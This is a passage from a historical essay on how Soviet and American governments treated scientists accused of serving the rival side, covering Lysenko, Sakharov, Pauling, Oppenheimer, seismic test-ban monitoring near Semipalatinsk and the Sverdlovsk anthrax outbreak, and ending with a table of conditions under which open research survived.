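Klyueva and Roskin kept a laboratory because the leadership wanted their drug, but Soviet geneticists had nothing comparable to offer. Trofim Lysenko taught that plants pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives, and he promised quick gains in farming. In August 1948 he told a meeting of the agricultural academy that the party's Central Committee had approved his report, which Stalin himself had edited.

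Lysenko's followers called genetics a bourgeois and foreign doctrine, an accusation broader than any of the five versions of the charge. It required no spy, payment or leaked document, and a geneticist could not refute it by showing that he had no foreign contacts. Institutes dismissed or demoted about 3,000 biologists, by the usual estimate, and officials closed laboratories and withdrew textbooks. The field's best-known figure, the plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, had already starved to death in prison in 1943, after police arrested him in 1940 on charges that included spying. Open genetics did not recover until Lysenko lost power in the mid-1960s.

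Ideologists wanted to treat physics the same way because they considered relativity and quantum mechanics philosophically suspect. They planned a national conference for March 1949, but the authorities cancelled it. In a well-known story, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, warned that there could be no bomb without those theories, and Stalin decided to leave the physicists in peace because he could always shoot them later. The story rests on much later recollections, and quarrels among the organisers may also have contributed to the cancellation. But the first Soviet nuclear test was only five months away, which gave Stalin an obvious reason to avoid disrupting it.

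Mistakes would also show sooner in physics than in biology. A bomb built on bad physics would fail in front of the people who had paid for it. Lysenko's failures were spread over thousands of farms, whose managers had good reasons to report success.

### The same calculation in Moscow and California

Building the bomb protected physicists, but a physicist who warned about its effects was in a more complicated position, as Andrei Sakharov's career shows. He had worked on Soviet hydrogen bombs since 1948. According to *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, a history by the American Institute of Physics, Kurchatov asked him in 1957 for an article denouncing the American "clean bomb", which the physicist Edward Teller had promised would produce hardly any fallout.

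Sakharov's answer was that no hydrogen bomb is clean. Every nuclear explosion releases neutrons, which turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. Plants absorb the carbon, people eat the plants, and half of the carbon-14 is still there after 5,700 years. Sakharov (1958), in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, calculated that an explosion of one megaton would eventually give each person a dose of 7.5 × 10^(−4) roentgens, an old unit of radiation. He assumed a future population of 30 billion and three cases of serious harm, such as cancer or hereditary disease, for every 10,000 roentgens. The number of victims per megaton is then

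(30 × 10^9) × (7.5 × 10^(−4)) × (3 × 10^(−4)) ≈ 6,750.

Sakharov gave the figure as 6,600. Radioactive strontium and caesium raised it to about 10,000.

The calculation assumes that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose. If very small doses did no harm, the estimate would exclude most of the victims. Radiation experts still use this assumption. On that basis, *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (von Hippel, 2022) combines modern estimates and gets between 1.3 and 5.2 million serious cases from the carbon-14 produced by all atmospheric tests. Sakharov's method gives 3 million. Nobody will be able to identify the victims, because many more people get the same diseases from other causes.

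A few months after Sakharov's article, the American chemist Linus Pauling published a similar estimate in *Science*. He expected 30 megatons of tests to cause 55,000 children to be born with gross defects, or about 1,800 per megaton. Sakharov's figure for hereditary disease from carbon-14 was 2,200. The estimates are close partly by luck, since both men had to guess at mutation rates and the size of future generations. But Pauling didn't need Soviet help to make his. He started calculating in the spring of 1958, after Willard Libby, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave a public speech about how much carbon-14 a megaton produces.

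The Soviet article, by contrast, began as commissioned propaganda, and the head of the bomb project chose what it would attack. Sakharov's figure has nevertheless held up for more than sixty years, so an American official who dismissed it because of its origin would have been wrong. Sakharov also went further than his commission required, writing that continued testing could not be reconciled with humanity or international law. His objection applied to Soviet tests too, though it was easier to print in June 1958, when Moscow had just announced a pause in its own testing.

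### Pauling's petition

Pauling had also organised a petition for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. He gave it to the United Nations in January 1958, and 11,021 scientists from 49 countries eventually signed. In June 1960 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, which was also investigating Pugwash, ordered him to name the people who had helped circulate it.

Dodd (1960), the subcommittee's acting chairman, explained the demand in a letter to a newspaper, *The Case of Dr. Pauling*. He wrote that the subcommittee wanted to know whether Communists had taken a substantial part in organising the petition and whether Soviet propaganda had used it, and that it was not investigating Pauling's opinions. He thought this mattered because he believed a Communist always acted under orders from a hostile government.

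The question was reasonable. An early version had 9,235 signatures, of which 3,769 came from communist countries and only 2,875 from the United States. Scientists in a communist state seldom signed political appeals in such numbers without official encouragement. Time's *He Believes* raised a better objection, that the petition did not mention inspection, so a government could have signed the agreement and cheated.

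But Dodd's reasons for demanding names were weak. He called it preposterous to suggest that the subcommittee would punish anyone, since many Americans shared Pauling's view and many of the helpers were foreigners. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had upheld the conviction of Lloyd Barenblatt, a psychology teacher who served six months in prison for refusing to answer another congressional committee's questions about Communism. Pauling could have gone to prison too. He sued to block the order, but the Federation of American Scientists reported that the trial court ruled it had no power to review the Senate's demand, and that an appeal court also turned him down. On 11 October he testified for four hours and again refused to name his helpers, but the subcommittee never cited him for contempt.

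In March 1961 the subcommittee accused Pauling of "consistent pro-Soviet bias" and said that communists had exploited the petition, according to The Press' *Pro-Soviet Bias* (1961). Communists probably had exploited it, in the sense that they amplified it. But the charge of bias concerned Pauling's opinions, which Dodd had said the subcommittee was not investigating. It was also a strange charge to make against a chemist whose best-known book Soviet ideologists had condemned. When Khrushchev resumed nuclear testing that autumn, Pauling protested to him as well.

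Research on fallout continued throughout the affair. The subcommittee had attacked the way Pauling collected signatures, which had no bearing on the amount of carbon-14 in the air. Anyone with suitable instruments could measure that, and many people did. In St. Louis, scientists tested children's baby teeth for strontium-90. The Atomic Energy Commission needed its own figures to argue that the tests were safe, so it could hardly stop others from studying the subject. A United Nations committee that included both superpowers also published regular reviews. Silencing Pauling would have removed the best-known advocate of one interpretation of the measurements, but other scientists would have kept making them.

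### Oppenheimer's clearance

The American government had more power over scientists who worked with secrets. Robert Oppenheimer had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In October 1949, a committee of official advisers that he chaired opposed a rush to build the hydrogen bomb. The advisers thought its unlimited power threatened whole populations. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead, and the United States tested a full-scale device in 1952.

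In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Robert Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance and charged him with past Communist associations and opposition to the hydrogen bomb. After a closed hearing of nearly four weeks, a board of three found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring the clearance. In June 1954 the commissioners also voted against restoring it, four to one, a day before the clearance would have expired. Notes from KGB files that became public in 2009 suggest that Soviet intelligence tried to recruit him and failed.

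Oppenheimer had given advice rather than done research on the danger, and the government had rejected that advice four years earlier. The main effect of the sanction was that he could no longer see the information he would have needed to advise on nuclear weapons. Pauling had never depended on secret information, so he could go on arguing from published data. The commissioners based their decision on Oppenheimer's character and associations, not his views about the bomb. But other advisers had read the charges and had reason to wonder how safe it was to oppose a weapon.

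### Sakharov's exile

For ten years after his article, Sakharov criticised Soviet testing from inside the weapons programme. When Khrushchev announced in July 1961 that tests would resume, Sakharov objected, and Khrushchev told him in front of the other scientists to leave politics to politicians. Sakharov obeyed, and that October he supervised the test of a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever exploded. By his own figure, it would eventually harm about half a million people. In 1962 he failed to stop the second of two nearly identical tests. He later wrote "You cannot sit on two chairs at once" about trying to be both a weapons designer and a critic.

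He had more success in 1963, when he urged officials to accept a ban on all tests except those underground. *Responsibility of the Scientist*, on sakharov.space, treats his persuasion of Khrushchev as the breakthrough. Von Hippel gives more weight to the Cuban missile crisis and worldwide protests against fallout. His account seems more likely, since the Americans had already proposed such a ban.

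Khrushchev had rebuked Sakharov but not punished him. Penalties began in 1968, when his essay calling for intellectual freedom reached foreign readers. The government removed him from weapons work, and he became the country's most famous defender of human rights. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975 but could not collect it, because officials said he still knew military secrets.

After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, Sakharov called for their withdrawal. The Bukovsky Archive's *8 January 1980 (Pb 177/X) Sakharov* (2017) contains the draft decree that the Politburo approved. It said his actions met the legal definition of treason and ordered his exile, without a trial, to end his "criminal contacts with citizens from capitalist States". On 22 January the police seized him in the street and flew him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. *Sakharov in exile, January-April 1980* (2023), from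 the dissident journal A Chronicle of Current Events, records that he refused to return his state medals because he felt he had deserved them.

According to The New York Times' *Moscow Complains Sakharov 'Blabbed' About Vital Secrets* (1980), the newspaper *Izvestia* told the public that Sakharov had "repeatedly blabbed" about state secrets. By then he had not worked on weapons for more than eleven years, and his talks with Western reporters were almost always about human rights. The lack of a trial suggests that the Politburo feared the publicity. It is weak grounds for judging the evidence, since a Soviet court would probably have convicted him anyway. The accusers may have believed the charge. When Sakharov's family obtained the KGB's memoranda on him, his stepdaughter found no hint that the allegations were invented, according to The Moscow Times' *KGB Files Say Sakharov Puppet of West*.

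In 1958 Sakharov wrote an article on fallout criticising an American bomb, for a Soviet journal and at the request of a powerful patron. By 1980, when he was exiled, he was speaking to foreigners without permission and criticising his own government's war. His exile was therefore not a punishment for studying fallout. Both his audience and his subject had changed, so we cannot tell from his case which change mattered more.

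### The peace group without permission

The treatment of Soviet peace campaigners comes closer to separating them. On 4 June 1982 eleven people in Moscow announced a Group to Establish Trust between the USSR and the USA. Most had been refused permission to emigrate, and several were scientists, but the group did no research. It proposed exchanges of schoolchildren and other direct contacts between ordinary citizens, and blamed neither government more than the other.

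The police cut off members' telephones and confined some of them to their homes. That August doctors held the group's founder, the artist Sergei Batovrin, in a psychiatric hospital for a month. Courts sent Alexander Shatravka, who had collected signatures for the group's appeal, to a labour camp for three years, and sentenced Oleg Radzinsky to a year in a camp and five years of exile. The authorities pressed others to leave the country, but the group survived in some form until the late 1980s.

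Velikhov's official committee of scientists, founded less than a year after the Trust Group, also warned of nuclear war and wanted contact with Americans, and its members travelled to Washington. The party had approved the committee and could rely on it to blame NATO. Permission was plainly important, but the Trust Group also appealed directly to the public and included people who wanted to emigrate, whom the KGB already distrusted. The comparison does not show what would have happened to academicians in good standing if they had studied nuclear winter without a patron, and no one seems to have tried.

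### How the punishments compared

The accusations in the two countries were much alike, but the punishments were not.

| Scientist | Main charge | Liberty | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolai Vavilov | Direction (spying) | Died in prison | His field was later banned |
| Vasily Parin | Leakage and spying | About six years in prison, until Stalin's death | Returned to research and in the 1960s directed an institute for space medicine |
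| Klyueva and Roskin | Leakage | Kept | Nothing published on KR for ten years |
| Andrei Sakharov | Leakage | Nearly seven years of exile | Lost weapons work, but still published some physics |
| Robert Oppenheimer | Direction | Kept | Lost his role as a government adviser, but kept his post at Princeton |
| Linus Pauling | Amplification, and direction of his helpers | Kept, under threat of prison | Gave up a senior post at Caltech under pressure, but kept publishing |

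The United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1953 after a public trial, but for passing secrets, not for research or advice. American scientists accused of disloyalty more often lost jobs, passports or clearances. These losses were serious, and the courts did not help Pauling. But he could attack the senators in newspapers and lectures while the case was going on, and Oppenheimer had lawyers and a hearing whose transcript the government published. A Soviet scientist who fought back in public risked a heavier sentence.

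Soviet punishments also became much milder over time. Stalin's police would probably have killed a man who did what Sakharov did in 1980, so Parin's fate is a poor guide to what Velikhov's scientists risked when they went abroad in 1983, although some of them were old enough to remember it. Aleksandrov's disappearance is not evidence either way, since nobody knows who was responsible.

Both governments were slow to correct their mistakes. The Soviet Communist Party took twelve years to clear Klyueva and Roskin, and Gorbachev let Sakharov return to Moscow in December 1986. The US Department of Energy annulled the decision against Oppenheimer in December 2022, fifty-five years after his death.

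## When could one side check what the other side's scientists said?

In July 1986, American seismologists set up instruments in Kazakhstan to find out whether the Soviet Union was secretly testing nuclear weapons. That October, American biologists went to Moscow to ask why dozens of people in Sverdlovsk had died of anthrax. The seismologists brought home recordings that anyone with the training could analyse, while the biologists had notes from a physician's lecture whose main claim was false.

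### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

An underground nuclear explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. The signals therefore differ in several ways. *Identifying Seismic Events*, a chapter of a 1988 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes these differences.

| | Underground nuclear explosion | Earthquake |
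|---|---|---|
| Depth | No deeper than about 2.5 km so far | Often more than 10 km |
| Main waves | Compression waves, which travel like sound | Shear waves, which shake the ground sideways |
| Waves along the surface | Weak for the size of the compression waves | Strong |
| Frequencies | More energy at high frequencies | More energy at low frequencies |

These differences are clear in large events but faint in small ones, which are also far more numerous. Each year, about 180 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more struck Soviet land, and about 4,000 of magnitude 2.5 or more. Miners also set off chemical explosions, which compress rock much as a bomb does. A country could also muffle a secret test by exploding the bomb in a large cavern, so that ten kilotons gave a signal like that of 100 tons of ordinary explosive.

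A country could also try to hide a nuclear test by conducting it during an earthquake. In July 1986 the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel showed Gorbachev why this might fail. A station in Norway had recorded an earthquake off Alaska that hid the signal of a Soviet test. When seismologists filtered out the low frequencies, which carried most of the earthquake's energy, the test's signal became visible, even though the explosion had only a few per cent of the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

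### From magnitude to yield

The two governments also disagreed about the size of Soviet explosions. A treaty of 1974, which both observed from 1976 although the Senate had not ratified it, limited tests to 150 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the equation that turns a magnitude M into a yield of q kilotons:

M = A + B log q + bias correction.

A and B come from explosions of known yield, which for the Americans were mostly in Nevada. The correction is needed because hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the rock beneath the Soviet sites lets them through, so the same bomb looks bigger in Kazakhstan. The Americans had seen this effect on their own territory in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska.

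In 1977 the scientists who advised the Air Force's monitoring centre agreed that Soviet tests needed a correction. To be sure of not underestimating any, they recommended only about half of what the data suggested. Because the scale is logarithmic, half the correction leaves the square root of the error. If the bias in Kazakhstan had been as large as in Alaska, a legal test of 150 kilotons would have looked like

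150 × √3.75 ≈ 290 kilotons.

From 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the limit on the size of nuclear tests. Van der Vink and Paine say it did so because it corrected for only half of the bias in its estimates of the tests' size. With a full correction, based on the best estimate of the bias, a few tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but no more than random error would produce if all of them had complied.

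Officials also treated random error as an opportunity to cheat. They said that a measurement might be wrong by a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300. But a 300-kiloton test had only about one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or less, and the same chance of being measured at 600 or more. Combining measurements from three independent kinds of wave would have cut the uncertainty from a factor of 2 to 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5. Paine was not neutral, because he worked for the organisation that ran the monitoring project in Kazakhstan, but readers can check this arithmetic themselves.

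### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

Gorbachev halted Soviet tests on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, and officials suggested that the Soviets might be cheating with small tests at their main site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

Thomas Cochran was a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group known for suing the government. He had been thinking about secret American tests, and Cochran (2026) recalls in an interview, *Prequel to Megatons to Megawatts*, that he first wanted seismometers only around the Nevada site. He realised nobody would pay for that because it would look like favouring the Soviet Union, and a colleague suggested monitoring both countries.

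Velikhov, the patron of nuclear winter research, was now advising Gorbachev. In October 1985 he suggested to von Hippel that a credible third party might check the Soviet halt. Von Hippel and Kurokawa (2019), in *Citizen Scientist*, describe how three candidates came to Moscow the following May. A group of parliamentarians could not take part unless the United States joined the halt, and the administration would not let the US Geological Survey participate. The third candidate, NRDC, agreed with the Soviet Academy on 28 May to put three stations around each country's main test site. The State Department had neither endorsed nor opposed the trip.

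Accounts conflict over who authorised the project on the Soviet side. Cochran says that Velikhov invited the Americans before he had the necessary permissions, which he never got. The team reached Moscow on 3 July with 20 tons of equipment and learned that it could not travel to Kazakhstan. Officials relented after Cochran and Velikhov signed a memorandum stating that recording nuclear tests was "not necessary to the success of the joint research". Velikhov later told von Hippel that hardliners in the Politburo had objected and Gorbachev had suggested dropping the plan, and that he had told Gorbachev the Americans were already there.

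The documents suggest more official backing than these stories do. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) dates the first station to 9 July 1986. That day the CPSU Central Committee passed a resolution, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), which supported the agreement, put Velikhov in charge and accepted a memorandum that the foreign minister and others had signed two weeks earlier. Velikhov may well have acted before asking, but he did get the party's approval.

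The resolution also directed the party's propaganda department to promote the project in *Pravda* and on television. The state had licensed the research and was using it for publicity. Unlike Soviet promotion of nuclear winter, this publicity carried a risk for the Soviet government. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) projected that the permanent instruments, in deep boreholes, would detect explosions of a few tons on the test site. A government testing secretly would have had good reason to keep them out. The memorandum weakened this assurance because Moscow could cite it when asking the Americans to stop recording, but such a request during the halt would have aroused suspicion.

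The first recordings showed earthquakes but no tests. On 21 July a station recorded a magnitude 4.6 earthquake 626 kilometres away, with clear signals up to at least 30 cycles a second. Seismologists needed such high-frequency data to identify small explosions. In September 1987 the two teams set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons near the Soviet site to test the instruments, and they did something similar in Nevada the following April.

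The American government was more reluctant than the Soviet government to host the other side's scientists. It would not give Soviet seismologists visas to visit the proposed Nevada sites unless they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a method that estimates a bomb's yield from how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried beside it. CORRTEX cannot detect a secret test because the site must be prepared in advance. In a joint experiment in 1988, CORRTEX put an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while distant Soviet seismometers put it at 140. Both methods had a margin of error, so the results did not prove a violation.

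The project had an early political effect. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, although negotiators dropped the measure that autumn. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, and the United States had never stopped. Congress forced a phase-out of American tests only in 1992. Von Hippel and Kurokawa trace that decision to the seismometers. But by then the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia and France had paused their tests, so it is hard to judge how much the project contributed.

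In 1988 American universities and the Geological Survey began building a longer-lasting network with the Soviet Academy. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past explosions. Van der Vink and Paine could compare four of these with recordings from Norway, and the measurements agreed to within about 30%. The American government stopped alleging "likely" violations of the 1974 treaty in February 1990, and the Senate approved the treaty that September. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018) conclude in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* that the earlier accusations were wrong.

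### A warhead on a cruiser

On the flight home from Nevada in April 1988, Cochran and Velikhov discussed what to measure next. Arms negotiators were arguing over nuclear cruise missiles on ships, and critics said nobody could verify a ban. The Soviet academician Valeri Barsukov had claimed that instruments could detect a warhead from kilometres away. Other scientists in both countries calculated a range of tens of metres.

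American and Soviet scientists tested such a check on 5 July 1989 aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, anchored off Yalta with one nuclear missile left in its launch tubes. Cochran (2011) reports in *The Black Sea Experiment* that the head of a Soviet weapons laboratory objected strenuously to providing a warhead, and that Gorbachev overruled him.

Radioactive materials emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, which the Americans' germanium detector could distinguish. From about 70 centimetres, it identified uranium and plutonium. Radiation spreads out as it travels, so at 70 metres the detector would have received only about a ten-thousandth as much. Soviet helicopters carried large neutron detectors, part of a naval system called "Sovietnik" (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009, *The Black Sea Experiment*), which found the warhead from about 70 metres. Two other Soviet instruments missed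 it, including one from Barsukov's own institute. The scientists agreed that shielding could defeat all these methods.

The experiment also indicated how much such a check could reveal about a warhead. A KGB officer was there to hold the Americans to ten minutes, but they collected data for about 24 minutes by adding periods of "calibration". They concluded that so little data could not reveal the warhead's design. Russian weapons laboratories disagreed, and they had some reason to. Cochran heard that scientists at Livermore had worked out the general type of warhead by comparing the data with American designs, though he thought this did the Soviet Union no harm.

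In December 1989 Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, rejected Cochran's suggestion that both navies store such warheads ashore, partly because there was no effective way to verify this. In September 1991 President Bush removed them from American surface ships anyway, and Gorbachev made a similar pledge the next week. Neither side inspected the other's ships, so the measurements can hardly have been decisive.

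### The anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals. American officials suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory there, which would have pointed to a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat.

At the October 1986 talks between the American and Soviet academies, the Americans could question Vladimir Nikiforov, a physician who had flown in to treat the anthrax victims. He said that livestock owners had used feed contaminated with anthrax, and that when animals fell ill, some owners slaughtered them and sold the meat on the black market. By his count, 96 people caught the disease. Seventeen had the skin form, which normally accounts for nearly all human cases in the country, and 79 had the intestinal form, which comes from eating infected meat. Sixty-four of the 79 died.

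He showed slides of autopsies with severe bleeding in the intestines, lungs and other organs. The physicians said that some families had more than one case, as one would expect if relatives had shared a meal. But they offered no map of where the victims had lived and worked. When Joshua Lederberg, who led the American delegation, asked whether anyone had tested the strain for unusual virulence, Nikiforov answered that the laboratory had confirmed it was anthrax and checked which antibiotics worked against it.

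Many American scientists were inclined to believe the account. Minutes kept by the National Academy of Sciences (1986) record Lederberg's hope that the discussion would remove "a needless point of controversy". The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had met the Soviet doctors in August, found their explanation plausible and said so publicly after they repeated it to American audiences in 1988. Hearing it again from the same people added little, since a false account can be as consistent as a true one. The slides were also less informative than they looked, because inhaled anthrax spreads in the blood and can make the intestines bleed too, so genuine pictures of damaged intestines could support a false account.

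Better evidence emerged after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 President Yeltsin said the military had caused the outbreak. Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden autopsy tissue from the KGB. In 1993 they published findings from 42 victims, whose chests showed the damage typical of inhaled anthrax.

Meselson led a team to the city to find out where the victims had been. The team used an official list of the dead, gravestones, and interviews with survivors and relatives to identify 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. Its study, published in *Science* in 1994, placed most of them in a narrow zone that ran about four kilometres from a military microbiology facility to the southern edge of the city. Animals had died in villages further along the same line, up to about 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on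 2 April 1979, shortly before people began to fall ill. Black-market meat might have produced a cluster of cases around a seller, but it would not explain why the cases lay along the path of the wind.

The method was not advanced. The Soviet authorities had the addresses and weather records in 1979, and an American epidemiologist given both could have tested the meat story within weeks.

### Why friendship was not enough

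Evgeniy Sverdlov, who led the Soviet delegation in October 1986, proposed frequent contact between scientists as another way to settle accusations. He said that if he were in frequent contact with Alexander Rich, a biologist in the American delegation, he could discount a claim that Rich was developing weapons. This is reasonable for Rich's own work, but contact with him would be much weaker evidence about a programme run by other people.

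Suppose an American thought it 50% likely that the Soviet Union had a secret programme, and that one in twenty eminent Soviet biologists would know about it if it existed. A friend among those biologists who never lied would deny knowing about a programme 95% of the time if there was one, and every time if there was not. His denial would therefore lower the probability only from 50% to 49%. Their friendship might make the American more confident that the denial was honest, but it would not make the friend more likely to know about a programme.

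Some of the Soviet delegates in Moscow told the Americans that they had first learned about the Sverdlovsk outbreak while preparing for the meeting. One said he did not think anyone was violating the Convention, although the secret programme, including Biopreparat, was active at the time. He may have believed it. The talks took place in the institute of Ovchinnikov, the programme's most influential advocate, who sent his regrets from abroad. Delegates invited the Americans to visit their laboratories and question the staff, but such visits could not show what was happening in closed laboratories elsewhere.

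Measurement was also harder in biology. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test thousands of kilometres away, but not a vessel growing bacteria. Lederberg told the meeting that a weapons plant could be fairly small, and that vaccine work used almost the same tools and training as weapons work. John Steinbruner, a political scientist in his delegation, said that controls would have to address intentions rather than capabilities. These difficulties made it hard to check whether a whole country was obeying the Convention, but they did not apply to the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which had left graves, tissue and witnesses.

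The American side avoided checks too. A Soviet diplomat complained that Moscow had just proposed legally binding measures to strengthen the Convention and that the Americans had been the first to object. Rich replied that reopening the treaty might weaken it. As a result, nobody found out whether Moscow would have accepted inspections that could expose its programme.

Some results of the talks did not depend on trust. Lederberg left behind a list of American research projects and the Pentagon's annual report on its biological defence work, and asked the Soviet Union to publish the equivalent. He explained that secrecy about Soviet laboratories encouraged the United States to expand its own research, which then alarmed Moscow. The Americans pressed for full publication of the Sverdlovsk cases. Nikiforov's lecture committed the Soviet side to dates, numbers and a cause that later investigators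 could compare with the evidence. Olga Yampolskaya, his assistant at the question session, went on to co-write the 1994 study that proved his account wrong.

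## Which conditions for open research do the Cold War cases support?

Investigators could explain the Sverdlovsk outbreak once they had the addresses, tissue and weather records that the Soviet state had kept from them. Access to such evidence is one of seven conditions that might explain why some research survived the charge of serving a rival while other research did not:

1. Patron: a person or body with standing in the state protects the work or pays for it.
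2. Publicity: the state gains when people hear of the finding.
3. Shared danger: the finding counts against both sides.
4. Repeatability: other scientists can repeat the work without secret data.
5. Independence: the rival supplies neither the money nor the agenda.
6. Counterpart: scientists in the rival state work on the same question.
7. Separation: scientists can study the subject without touching a secret programme or a doctrine that the state protects.

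### Ten cases

The table marks each condition as present, absent or disputed. "Disputed" means the evidence conflicts, or the condition held for only part of the period or the work. Pugwash appears twice because it had to satisfy two governments. For Soviet scientists the rival was the United States, so independence for them means independence from American money and ideas. The table omits Oppenheimer, whose offence was advice rather than research, and the Moscow Trust Group, which did no research.

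| Case | Outcome | Patron | Publicity | Shared danger | Repeatability | Independence | Counterpart | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash, American side | Survived | Disputed | Absent | Present | Present | Disputed | Present | Absent |
| Fallout research, US | Survived | Disputed | Absent | Present | Present | Present | Present | Absent |
| Nuclear winter, US | Survived | Disputed | Absent | Present | Present | Present | Present | Absent |
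| Recombinant DNA safety, US | Survived | Present | Disputed | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Pugwash, Soviet side | Licensed | Present | Disputed | Present | Present | Disputed | Present | Disputed |
| Nuclear winter, USSR | Licensed | Present | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Present | Present |
| Seismic monitoring, USSR | Licensed | Present | Present | Disputed | Present | Absent | Present | Disputed |
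| Genetics, USSR, 1948 to mid-1960s | Suppressed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present | Present | Present | Absent |
| KR cancer treatment, USSR | Made secret | Present | Disputed | Absent | Absent | Present | Present | Absent |
| Sverdlovsk inquiry, USSR, before 1992 | Suppressed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present | Present | Absent |

Shared danger comes closest to separating the seven successes from the three failures. But the geneticists and cancer researchers were not warning of any danger, so the condition is absent by default in two of the failures. Sverdlovsk is the only failure that tests it, and there the truth would have embarrassed only the Soviet Union. Shared danger is also unsurprisingly common among the successes, since large catastrophes seldom stop at a border.

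Soviet officials cared more about who was blamed for a danger than about who would suffer from it. They punished the Trust Group, which blamed neither side more than the other, and approved Velikhov's committee, which blamed NATO. In the United States, blaming both sides was a good defence against the charge of taking orders from Moscow. A scientist who wanted to be safe in both countries would have done best to describe a danger without assigning blame.

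Other researchers could repeat the work in every successful case, but not in two of the failures. Repeatability helps because people can accept a result without trusting one person's loyalty. Senators could attack Pauling, but other laboratories were measuring the same carbon-14. Repeatability was not enough to protect Soviet genetics, where anyone with fruit flies could repeat the basic experiments but the authorities still closed the laboratories.

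Separation is missing from all three failures, but also from three of the four American successes. Fallout and nuclear winter both bore directly on American weapons policy, and scientists kept studying them. The condition is also somewhat circular, because a subject becomes protected when a state decides to protect it. The Soviet leadership made the KR treatment secret in 1947, sixteen years after Roskin published his first results, so the condition would have been little help in predicting in 1946 whether Klyueva and Roskin could publish.

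Independence is the most surprising condition, because it is present in all three failures and not clearly present in any of the Soviet successes. The nuclear winter modellers and the seismologists both relied on American help, but they needed high-level permission to accept it, and that permission, rather than the help itself, protected them.

In every case, researchers on the other side studied the same subject, so their presence cannot explain why the outcomes differed. It may still be necessary, because a discussion with the other side requires someone there who studies the subject.

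### Survival in America and permission in Moscow

American scientists who studied fallout and nuclear winter had no guaranteed backer, and their government gained nothing from their warnings. But they could choose among employers, funders and publishers, and government agencies sometimes needed the same facts. The Atomic Energy Commission, for example, needed measurements of fallout.

In the United States, a patron and independent money did more for influence than for survival. Pugwash could meet on Eaton's money, but it had to break with him to attract government advisers. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, lists Wiesner, Bethe and Rabi among the members of the first President's Science Advisory Committee, so the men who later made Pugwash respectable had won official trust elsewhere. Abrams (2001) likewise argues, in a review of Evangelista's book, that governments listened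 to antinuclear scientists because the scientists were credible. Without that credibility, they could have gone on meeting, but fewer officials would have listened.

Soviet scientists needed a patron even to take part, and the patron had to ask the Communist Party's Central Committee for permission. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, traced one such request through the committee's archive. On 5 January 1960, Rotblat wrote to Topchiev to propose a Pugwash meeting in Geneva that might settle technical disagreements in the official talks on a nuclear test ban. On 26 January, the president of the Academy of Sciences and a colleague asked the Central Committee to approve sending a delegation. The request reached the party's Secretariat on 23 February, seven weeks after Rotblat's letter. An American whom Rotblat invited could decide for himself whether to attend, though he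 might worry about how a Senate committee would react.

If survival includes the freedom to reach unwelcome results, the three Soviet successes were only partial. Nobody could put the general staff's war scenario into Aleksandrov's model, and the Soviet government kept a pretext for asking the seismologists to stop recording.

Patronage did not guarantee openness either, as Klyueva and Roskin found. The contrast between Velikhov's open projects and Ovchinnikov's secret one suggests a better version of the publicity condition. A closed state is likely to permit open research when it wants something that only openness can provide, such as a foreign audience, a channel to the rival's advisers or proof that it has stopped testing. If the benefit depends on secrecy, as it does with a weapon, a powerful patron may make openness even less likely.

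### A forecast that the censors cut

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), which is not in the table, provides a rough test of these conclusions. The United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries founded it near Vienna in 1972. Its staff used systems analysis, the mathematical modeling of large problems, to study energy, water, food and the environment. The idea for the institute came from President Johnson's administration in the mid-1960s.

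*The Power of Systems* (Rindzevičiūtė 2016) describes how carefully the institute's founders kept politics out. House rules barred classified data, and the leaders chose a cryptic name because they thought an obscure technical body would attract less scrutiny. In effect, they had made repeatability and separation house rules. Rindzevičiūtė's summary of the book calls the institute a "rare zone of freedom, communication, and negotiation".

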